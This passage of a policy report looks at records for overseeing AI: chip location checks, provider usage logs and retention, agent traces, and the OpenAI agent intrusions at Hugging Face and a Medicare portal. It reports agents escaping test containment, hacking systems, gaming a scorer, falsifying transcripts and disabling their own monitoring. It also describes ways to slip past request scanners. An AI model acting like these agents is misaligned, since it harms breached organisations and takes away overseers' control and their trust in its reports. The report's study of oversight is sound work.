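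Some errors would also trouble an inspector more than a customer. Before version 1.3, the inventory sometimes showed duplicate serial numbers for GB200 chips. An owner who knows how many chips they bought can tolerate that for a while, but an inspector using serial numbers to look for missing chips would have had false leads or missed real ones.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, compares enforcement options and favors timed checks over inventory-management tools, video inspections and mailing chips in for examination. It recommends sending inspectors to follow up on suspicious results. NVIDIA already visits some customers to confirm that its products are where they should be, and says it will continue.

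Under CSET's proposal, a third party certified by the Bureau of Industry and Security, not the chip maker, would run the servers. A single body would also track where each chip belonged, even after several resales. NVIDIA currently runs the servers for Fleet Intelligence and earns money from the customers it would be checking. Recent political pressure in Washington gives it a strong reason to catch smugglers, but that reason may weaken when the pressure eases.

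### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make location checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Eight House members from both parties introduced a House version the same month, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes measures the bill might require, including software that proves a chip's identity and regular check-ins with a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips.

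The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026. Senators were then considering it and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In its toughest form, the chip-security bill would require a chip to signal its location whenever it came online. NVIDIA has asked Congress to give a firmer legal basis to the November remote-access rule, which restricts whom foreign data centres may rent chips to.

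CSET recommends letting companies try different kinds of location check. After a testing period, the Bureau of Industry and Security would decide whether to require a particular one.

A law would also create paying customers for these checks. GeoComply, which sells location checks, co-published *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper urging Congress to pass the bill. Export licences can have a similar effect without a new law. Martin reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) that the November rules require a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that he worried about delays for honest customers, but that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if doing so helped it get approval.

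O'Gara and colleagues had expected something like this. They describe location checks as a cheap way for owners to prove they still have their chips, which could spare countries from broader restrictions. An honest data centre in Malaysia may well want such proof, even though it has no other use for the location data.

### Objections

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. He says they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it.

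The independent studies mostly support Foster on feasibility. IAPS found that software-only timing checks would be fairly cheap, and CSET calls the cost manageable but "non-trivial". The industry has a better case when it calls the checks untested, because running smoothly for cooperative customers doesn't show that they would work against smugglers.

Chinese officials object to the possibility of American control. After American politicians called for location checks, China's main cybersecurity regulator summoned NVIDIA to ask whether its chips contained back doors. NVIDIA strongly denied that they did, and software experts told Reuters that the company could add location checks without weakening its chips' security. Anyone can read the monitoring program's published code to see what it sends, but the chips' firmware is mostly closed-source.

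The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that timed checks protect privacy. A check that only requires a chip to sign a random number does not need the customer's data or code, so it can reveal far less than the full set of health measurements. American officials would still use it to learn roughly where foreign companies keep their chips, and no technical safeguard is likely to make the Chinese government welcome that.

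Drawing on a workshop with hardware security researchers, O'Gara and colleagues warn that these mechanisms need strong protection against tampering, perhaps even by states, and that careless design could help governments spy on legitimate users. Keeping the check to a signed reply would limit the risk of spying, but not of tampering.

Another objection is that even an accurate location reading doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Regulators would therefore still need to know who was renting the chips. Location checks can, however, reveal that chips have left the building where renters' identities are checked.

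CSET expects location checks to help mainly by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. Someone has to investigate those leads, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the Bureau of Industry and Security as extremely short of resources. Better leads would let the bureau's few investigators choose where to go, but a system that flagged every chip that responded slowly or not at all could easily give them more leads than they could investigate.

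## Usage logs kept by model providers

Records about chips can show where computing happens and who pays for it, but not what people ask a model to do. The company that serves the model can see those requests, because every prompt and answer normally passes through its servers in readable form. What it logs depends mostly on what it needs to bill customers, help companies supervise their staff, and find people who abuse the service.

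### Bills, audit logs and stored prompts

Billing records count the tokens that each account sends and receives, usually by model and by day. Both the provider and the customer can read the totals. OpenAI classes these records as "system data", a category that also includes account details and usage statistics but not prompts or answers. Its 30-day limit on stored prompts does not cover system data, and tax law generally requires companies to keep invoices for years. Billing records therefore tend to be kept longer than prompts and answers, although they contain less information.

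Usage counts can still expose some misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used Claude's answers to train rival models. At the peak, they exchanged nearly 3 million messages a day with Claude through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged fewer than 860 messages a day, which would not look unusual on a business customer's bill. Anthropic searches account data for irregular patterns that link such accounts.

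Audit logs are for the customer's own administrators. They typically record who signed in, created an access key or changed a setting, and usually leave out the conversations. A company's security team may copy the logs into its own monitoring software and keep them as long as it likes. Some customers also want the content, and Google Cloud lets them save samples of requests and responses to their own database table. An outside overseer would normally have to ask the customer for the logs or the samples.

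Anthropic also keeps an audit log of its reviewers' access to customers' stored conversations. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the log records every instance of access, and reviewers cannot suppress or change the entries. Eligible customers can request logs of this access. Few commercial logs record the provider's own conduct, and this one exists because customers worry about snooping. Because Anthropic runs the log, it protects customers better against individual employees than against the company itself.

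Records from abuse monitoring would interest most overseers because they can contain the prompts and answers. The Google entries below come from Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, as it stood in late November 2026.

| Service | What the provider stores | For how long | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, by default | Prompts, answers and the results of automatic checks | Up to 30 days | Automated systems and some staff |
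| Anthropic's most capable models, by default | All prompts and answers | At least 30 days | Automated systems, and a few approved reviewers in cases such as a safety flag |
| Most of Google's own models | Prompts that an automatic check finds suspicious | Up to 90 days | Authorised staff |
| Other companies' most advanced models on Google's cloud | All prompts and answers | Up to 30 days | Automated systems, and authorised staff for flagged prompts |

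These retention periods change often. Google kept flagged prompts for 30 days in July 2025 and now keeps them for up to 90 days. For the most advanced models, it listed 60 days in May 2026 and 30 by November. OpenAI's default did not change over those months. All three companies can keep some material longer, for example when the law requires it.

By default, Google does not log prompts for this kind of monitoring if the customer has a Cloud Master Agreement, which is a negotiated contract. The 90-day figure may therefore apply to a suspicious prompt from a customer on Google's standard online terms, but often does not apply to one from a large company.

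### What companies have found in the logs

A case Anthropic published in September 2026 shows why a provider might want to compare many conversations. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised their members as human. About three-quarters of the profiles that users saw were AI personas powered by Claude. The studio also paid real people to appear on video calls and follow users on social media to make the apps seem genuine.

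In two weeks of activity in April, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas, at least 25,000 people who had talked to them, and about 2.36 million messages from Claude. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it.

The investigators also found that in a few of the exchanges they sampled, Claude's reasoning identified the harm, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, but the model stayed in character. A billing record could not have shown this failure. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies, Apple and Google.

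Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable or new, so they can't be used to estimate how common such schemes are or how many the company misses. They are also Anthropic's own accounts of its customers, so an overseer would need the underlying records to check how the company had handled a warning or whether it had overlooked a valuable client's misconduct.

Staff can't read millions of conversations, and customers would object if they tried. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues at Anthropic describe a system that has a model do the reading:

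1. The model summarises each conversation, noting things such as its topic and language, with instructions to leave out private details.

2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.

3. The model writes a title and description for each group, and the system drops groups that come from too few people or conversations.

4. The model arranges the remaining groups under broader headings, which staff can browse without opening the conversations.

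The researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It sorted them correctly 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. They then used it on a million real conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

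A regulator could learn a good deal from Clio's summaries about how people use a model, with less risk to users' privacy. But Clio drops small groups, which hides a lone poisoner along with people whose privacy deserves protection, such as a lone patient. It is therefore better at finding trends and coordinated abuse than at finding one dangerous person. Anthropic also excluded some customers with zero-retention agreements from the analysis.

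### Customers who pay for no record

OpenAI makes business customers with zero data retention responsible for making sure their users follow its rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the option never covered the Free, Plus, Go and Pro versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI may therefore keep no copy of a question an employee asks at work, even though it keeps a copy when the employee types the same question at home into one of those versions.

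Zero-retention agreements also have exceptions. OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, because American law requires it to report them. Some features, such as saved conversations and uploaded files, cannot work without storage. Anthropic likewise keeps files uploaded through its file-storage feature until the customer deletes them, whatever the customer's retention agreement. An investigator may therefore find some data even for a customer with zero retention, but what survives depends on which features the customer used.

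Anthropic's September report also describes people who used zero retention to hide what they were doing. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned for a military institute, could have made a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform routed its traffic through the United States and used a zero-retention service to conceal the content.

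The filter worked in this case because it could check each request without storing it. The investigation got further, probably because the platform's developers also used Claude through other accounts, outside the zero-retention service. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days. The scientists kept reaching Claude through partners with zero retention.

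Confidential inference would go further than zero retention, because it hides prompts from the provider even while the model answers them.

### Misuse discovered after 45 days

Suppose someone misuses a model on 1 March and the provider learns of it 45 days later, on 15 April. The table shows what would remain if the provider kept every prompt for a fixed period. The last column covers a campaign that ran every day in March.

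| Retention | A single request made on 1 March | A campaign from 1 to 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| 0 days | Deleted at once | Nothing left |
| 30 days | Deleted on 31 March | About the second half left |
| 60 days | Available until 30 April | All available |
| 90 days | Available until 30 May | All available |

With 60 days of retention, the investigator has 15 days before the first prompts are deleted. If a court order takes three weeks and nobody stops the deletion in the meantime, the single request and roughly the first week of the campaign will be gone. With 90 days of retention, both would still be in the log.

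Under zero retention, a provider still has billing records, account details and any warnings that automatic checks produced at the time. In the dating case, Anthropic might have known that a group of accounts had used enough tokens for millions of messages, but it would have had no messages showing that the personas were posing as people. The studio and some of its victims might have kept copies, but an investigator would first have had to find them.

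A longer retention period may not help if the provider stores only flagged prompts. If Google's classifier (the program that looks for signs of abuse) missed the request on 1 March, Google never stored it, so the 90-day retention period makes no difference. A 30-day log of all prompts would be more useful to someone who discovered the misuse after 20 days. A provider also can't recover earlier requests that it didn't store by changing a customer's settings. When an Anthropic customer turns retention on, it applies only to new requests.

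### The case for deleting prompts

Many of the people described in prompts never chose the AI provider. A lawyer may paste in a client's confession, or a hospital may paste in a patient's notes. The client and the patient cannot inspect the provider's security, and they gain little from a log meant to catch hackers. Deleting the log gives them protection that doesn't depend on how the provider behaves later.

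Stored data can also be put to new uses. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. The order did not affect API customers with zero retention. Logs are also a target for thieves, and a provider that holds many companies' secrets is a more attractive target than any one of those companies.

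Companies also have practical reasons for not wanting model providers to keep their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that firms that add a supplier with access to sensitive data may have to notify all their customers and rewrite contracts. Rules also restrict who may read privileged legal papers, drug-safety reports and inside financial information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that businesses found it hard to use Anthropic's best models with sensitive information while the company insisted on keeping their data.

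Misuse investigations also raise the worry that a few private companies can watch an enormous amount of intellectual work. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The company notes in its report that researchers inadvertently reveal secrets that could be useful for defence, and that AI companies can see things that governments cannot. A scientist doing legitimate work could reasonably find that alarming.

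Some users do not know which company is logging their requests. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company, who believed they were using Moonshot's model, exposed internal code and working passwords to Anthropic, an American company.

The case for deleting usage logs is strong for routine business use, because keeping them puts many people's secrets at risk to catch very few offenders. The case is weaker for a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers, because the people harmed would have had no say in the customer's contract. Even then, a provider would need to show that it could not catch the attacker with a less intrusive record.

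### Attempts at a compromise

The least intrusive option is to scan each request as it arrives and store nothing. This works when one request is plainly dangerous, but it can't connect related requests, so an attacker can divide the work into harmless-looking pieces. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats an example in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Attackers can also send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through.

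Another option is to store only what the scanner flags, as Google does for most of its own models. OpenAI has a version called Safety Retention, which it can impose on particular customers for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. Storing only flagged traffic avoids keeping most users' data, but if the provider later improves the scanner, it can't run the new version on old unflagged traffic to find what it missed.

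From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required all usage logs from its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to be kept for 30 days, including for customers who had zero retention on its other models. In a risk report quoted by Channel Insider, Anthropic predicted that this would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". To use such models on AWS, customers had to choose a setting called "provider_data_share".

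OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative on 19 August, and Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Anthropic had consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention until they move to the new system.

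*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a monitoring system that entered public beta in November. Anthropic's software, or in some cases the cloud company's, scans a rolling window of the prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account for patterns across sessions and accounts. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen passwords, and AI agents that go beyond what their users intended.

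When the software finds such a pattern, it sends the customer's security team an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The team can then look up the conversations and work out what happened. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, works similarly but also sends OpenAI the type and severity of the activity, so that OpenAI can decide whether to act against the account. A customer who disagrees can show OpenAI the conversations. Neither company's announcement gives an error rate.

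These systems suit a bank when an employee misbehaves or someone steals a password, because the bank wants to catch the culprit. They are much less suitable when the customer is the culprit. If the dating studio had qualified for one, it would have held the evidence against itself. The Stack reports that Anthropic's customers store the data under their own retention policies, so a dishonest customer might keep it only briefly. Much therefore depends on how carefully providers choose eligible customers, and on whether an alert can lead to a ban without the customer's help.

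Storing prompts and answers in the customer's own cloud account can help an outside overseer, though the designers probably did not intend this. A provider would find it harder to alter records in a bank's account than in its own log, and a banking regulator may already have the power to inspect them. But an overseer would have to collect records from many customers, and a customer with no regulator might refuse.

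Google has taken a similar approach with Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), a version of its model for security work. Google may store prompts and answers inside the customer's environment for up to 30 days and turn them into anonymised "shingles", usually short overlapping strings of words. Software can compare shingles to find near-identical texts, which should help with attackers who send hundreds of variations of a prompt but would help less with those who ask several quite different questions.

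### What European law will require

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants, assess people's credit or grade exams, and those that serve as safety components in products such as machinery. The records must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and follow how it performs in use.

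The Act gives a detailed list of minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The maker of a hiring tool has more freedom to decide which events to record.

| | High-risk systems under the AI Act | OpenAI's default abuse log |
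|---|---|---|
| Who keeps it | The system's provider and the organisation using it, for logs under their control | OpenAI |
| What it contains | Events relevant to risk and performance | Prompts, answers and the results of automatic checks |
| How long | At least six months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Why | To trace how the system worked | To enforce OpenAI's rules and prevent harm |

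The European duty is to keep logs for at least six months, and OpenAI normally keeps its abuse log for no more than 30 days, so a company cannot meet the duty by relying on that log. Suppose an employer's software, which uses an OpenAI model, rejects an applicant on 1 March and the applicant complains on 1 July. OpenAI will normally have deleted the prompt by the end of March, but the software company and the employer would have to keep the logs they control until at least 1 September. National authorities can demand the software company's logs with a reasoned request.

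Those logs may still not settle the complaint. They might show which version of the software ran, what score it gave and whether a person changed the result, but not the full prompt. Article 12 also does not specifically require a log that would reveal tampering. A software company that wanted to hide a biased ranking would hold the evidence against itself, much like the customers in Anthropic's new system.

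A company can meet the duties even if its model provider retains nothing. For example, a hiring-software company can ask OpenAI to store nothing and keep the necessary records itself. This may be better for applicants' privacy because fewer companies hold their details, but an investigator would then have no second copy at OpenAI to check against the company's.

Most of the misuse in Anthropic's report falls outside these duties, because a general-purpose model used for a dating scam or a cyberattack is not usually a high-risk system under the Act. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must track and report serious incidents, but the Act sets no minimum retention period for users' prompts.

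The logging duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect a week earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, companies that sell or use these systems in Europe can mostly decide for themselves how long to keep logs, within the limits of data-protection law and the rules of their industry.

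## Records of what AI agents did

A log of prompts and answers gives a fairly complete picture of a chat, because the model can only reply. An AI agent can also act, using tools its developer gives it, such as a web browser, a company database or a command line. It may take hundreds of steps before it gives a final answer, and that answer can look fine even if one of the steps deleted the wrong file. To find the mistake, someone has to read the agent trace, the step-by-step record of what the agent was told, what it wrote and which tools it used.

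Developers pay for traces mainly because agents are hard to debug. An agent may take different steps each time it runs, so a developer who can't reproduce a failure needs a record of it. Traces also show which steps use the most tokens and therefore cost the most. A firm that sells an agent to other businesses also wants traces in case a client asks why the agent cancelled an order. Companies such as LangChain and Datadog sell software that collects and displays traces.

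### A trace of one refund

Many tracing products support a format from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how programs record their operations. The format divides a trace into spans, each of which records one operation, its start and end times, and the larger operation it belongs to. OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI also set standard labels for details such as the model's name and the number of tokens, whoever built the agent. This lets a company change its monitoring supplier without rewriting its agent.

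Suppose a shop's agent handles a complaint about a damaged kettle. An invented trace might look like this:

| Span | Operation | Started at | Took | Recorded details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoke_agent (the whole task) | 0.0 s | 8.0 s | Agent's name: refund_helper |
| 2 | chat (a call to the model) | 0.1 s | 2.0 s | 1,850 tokens read, 60 written |
| 3 | execute_tool: look_up_order | 2.1 s | 0.4 s | No error |
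| 4 | chat | 2.5 s | 3.1 s | 2,140 tokens read, 95 written |
| 5 | execute_tool: issue_refund | 5.6 s | 0.7 s | No error |
| 6 | chat | 6.3 s | 1.6 s | 2,260 tokens read, 110 written |

If the model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, this refund cost about 2.3 cents. More than four-fifths of that was for reading, because the agent resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. A developer processing a hundred thousand refunds would want to know this, since the total would be about $2,300.

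If the kettle cost $18 and the agent refunded $180, this trace would show only that the refund tool ran without an error. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, recording the text of prompts and answers or the details passed to tools is optional, and the recommended default is to leave them out because they may contain personal data. If the shop had recorded them, its developer could see whether the database returned the wrong price or the model added a zero.

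The common format would help an overseer, since one program could read traces from many companies. But the traces may lack the most useful contents, and busy companies often save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. The format also doesn't stop a company from editing a trace before handing it over.

### Signed reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this part of a trace may carry a signature. When an agent pauses to use a tool, the developer's software runs the tool and sends the result and the model's earlier reasoning back to the provider. The provider needs that reasoning to continue the task, and a signature lets it check that nobody has changed it.

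Anthropic signs each block of Claude's reasoning, and its API rejects altered blocks. The output of Google's Gemini includes "thought signatures", which hold the reasoning in encrypted form. Both features keep a conversation intact while the customer holds it.

An outsider can't check these signatures the way a customer checks a chip's attestation, because neither company publishes a key for doing so. An investigator could send a signed block back to the API to see whether it was accepted, but would then be relying on the provider's answer. The provider could also sign false reasoning. The signature doesn't cover what the tools did, so it could not confirm the size of the kettle refund. When Google made its checks stricter for Gemini 3 in late 2025, it documented a dummy value that lets developers skip them when bringing in a conversation from another model. That is sensible for a feature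 meant to keep conversations going, but it would be a serious weakness in a system of evidence.

A customer who keeps every trace may still know less about why an agent did something than the provider could, because the provider may show only a summary of the agent's reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning and showed users a summary. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor the reasoning, which it thought would be more informative if the model was not trained to make it presentable. Anthropic showed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, partly to help users judge its answers, but switched to summaries with Claude 4 three months later to prevent misuse. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone can download, shows its full reasoning.

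### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It had also tried to keep them off the internet. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

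OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, describes warnings the company had well before the break-in. In late May, an internal team noticed that agents were leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. Staff rebuilt the service and resumed the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood that the agents were coordinating.

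Hugging Face detected the break-in first. It uses a language model to sort through security warnings, and a combination of those warnings exposed the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model behind it. Over the following days, the two companies held different parts of the evidence:

| Date in July | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
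|---|---|---|
| 13 | Cuts off the intruder | Unaware of the intrusion |
| 16 | Announces the attack, culprit unknown | |
| 17 | | Asks, as a customer of Hugging Face, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about its own systems, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | Confirms that evidence from the two investigations matches | Finds Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and tells Hugging Face |
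| 21 | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The credentials connected the two investigations. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack and had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenTelemetry lets companies match their records by passing an identifier with a request from one company's servers to another's, but the requests made in a break-in don't include such an identifier.

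OpenAI could probably have detected the incident much sooner from its agents' traces. The company now uses a model to monitor its agents' reasoning and actions, and estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, but it is plausible given how openly the agents discussed their plans. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated such monitoring on staff who used agents for coding. The models under test also lacked the safeguards of the commercial version, although the experiment was more dangerous than the commercial product.

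### Reading 17,000 actions

Hugging Face had more evidence than most victims would. Its own logs recorded what happened on its servers, and while shutting out the intruder, it recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. The company's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which investigators sorted into roughly 6,280 groups and compared with Hugging Face's own logs.

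To get through so much material, Hugging Face had AI agents read the log, reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company reports that this took hours instead of the days it would normally take.

The investigators first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own servers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another company.

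In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) found it infuriating that a company attacked by OpenAI's models could not use OpenAI's models to defend itself. Hugging Face itself said, more mildly, that the episode was no argument against safeguards and that defenders should have a model of their own ready. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* attributes the problem to providers being unable to check who was asking or where the logs came from. Identity checks for security teams would help providers establish who is asking. OpenMined suggests that the logs could also come with proof of their origin, which might justify a narrow exception, but it sells no finished product that provides such proof.

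Even a good log of actions can mislead readers about motives. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's first statement gave the same explanation. But *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR with a researcher from Redwood Research, later examined the agents' reasoning and found that they could already produce the answers. They broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Hugging Face could not have learned that motive from its own servers.

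The agents' records need checking too. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Later in the year, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

### The request for the traces

In late July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agent traces "so the entire research community can study what happened" (The Next Web, *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*). He also asked for $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised a technical report in the coming weeks, with help from outside advisers, but did not agree to release the traces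 or provide the computing power.

The report appeared on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the 37-page report contains no code and leaves out the instructions OpenAI gave the agents. It also omits the messages between agents that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier.

METR published its own 91-page analysis the same day. Three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they could study about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The first sets of transcripts were incomplete. After METR pointed this out, OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them a fuller set. There was so much material that the researchers left most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable".

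This was far more access than outsiders usually get, but OpenAI set the terms. It chose the period METR could examine and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also limited that report to thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning, whereas METR's private report had used more than a hundred. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free API credits.

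METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. It says this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the traces would not have to worry about future invitations.

Other researchers studied the agents' actions without being invited to. On 25 September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* presented more than 80,000 scripts and other fragments, reassembled from material that the agents had left on public websites. Hugging Face recognised the contents from its own investigation but had not known about these copies, which had been public for over two months. The collection can't replace the transcripts that METR read, because it mostly shows what the agents tried to run, not the instructions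 or reasoning behind it.

### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, learned of an intrusion from OpenAI, whose agent had carried it out. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs got into parts of the Medicare statistics portal that the government says were not public. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files.

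OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident, but did not tell the agency until 10 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian, says the notice was a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Someone read it the next day. The agency told Australia's cybersecurity authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI has said it wanted to finish investigating before giving a full account, and that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

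The email arrived 84 days after the break-in. An agency that deleted its server logs after 90 days would have had six days left to save the ones it needed, which would otherwise have been gone by 22 September. OpenAI could reconstruct the events only because it had kept its own records for at least two months, longer than it normally keeps its business customers' prompts.

The two sides still disagreed about what the model did. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI said the model had accessed aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had also written files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining. Both said there was no evidence that it had reached patients' records. A complete trace would show whether the model had tried to write a file,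 and the server's logs, if they survived, could show whether it had succeeded.

### Who can demand a trace

A business that buys an agent may insist on seeing its traces, and the seller has a reason to agree. Hugging Face and Services Australia had bought nothing from OpenAI that would entitle them to the traces of its experiments. A developer who pays for tracing software also gains nothing from a feature that sends traces to outsiders its agent has harmed. The Next Web adds that publishing the traces would show competitors how OpenAI's systems behave without safeguards.

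The law fills little of this gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty to report serious incidents under the European Union's AI Act begins only when a company puts a model on the market. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in never reached the market. Even where the duty applies, a company can report to a regulator without giving the victim a trace. Delangue has called for a law requiring companies to publish traces showing what their engineers asked for and what the agents did.

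American officials have used their general powers. On 4 August, a group of state attorneys general (2026) asked OpenAI to preserve all its material on the intrusion, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena. These steps can preserve evidence and may reveal some of it, but they are slow, and a victim needs help within hours. Fortune (2026) reports that after another incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a wiki site as a message board, the company argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

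### Reasons to keep traces private

The commercial objection is that raw reasoning can reveal how a company trains its models, and competitors could use that reasoning to train their own models. OpenAI limited METR's quotations for this reason. The objection has some force against publishing thousands of complete transcripts, but much less against telling a victim which of its files an agent opened.

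Traces, like stored prompts, can also expose people who had nothing to do with the incident. An agent that breaks into a company may copy personal details of the company's users. Swarm traces removed personal information before publication, and Hugging Face asked for usernames to be removed as well. Redacting a long trace is slow, though redaction matters less when the recipient already has the data.

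Security is the strongest reason to delay publishing the traces. Those from July contained working credentials and details of flaws that software companies had not yet fixed, so publishing them at once could have helped other attackers. Ticong argues that researchers could study the agents' behaviour without live passwords or usable attack code. The victim, however, needs to know immediately which passwords an agent stole so it can replace them.

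Companies may also fear that a trace would be used against them in court. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main American anti-hacking law. A company that expects such questions has a reason to have its lawyers read everything before sharing it, which may be why victims wait. A rule could reduce this conflict by requiring companies to send victims a short, early notice listing the affected systems, times and credentials, and leaving the full trace to a regulator or court.

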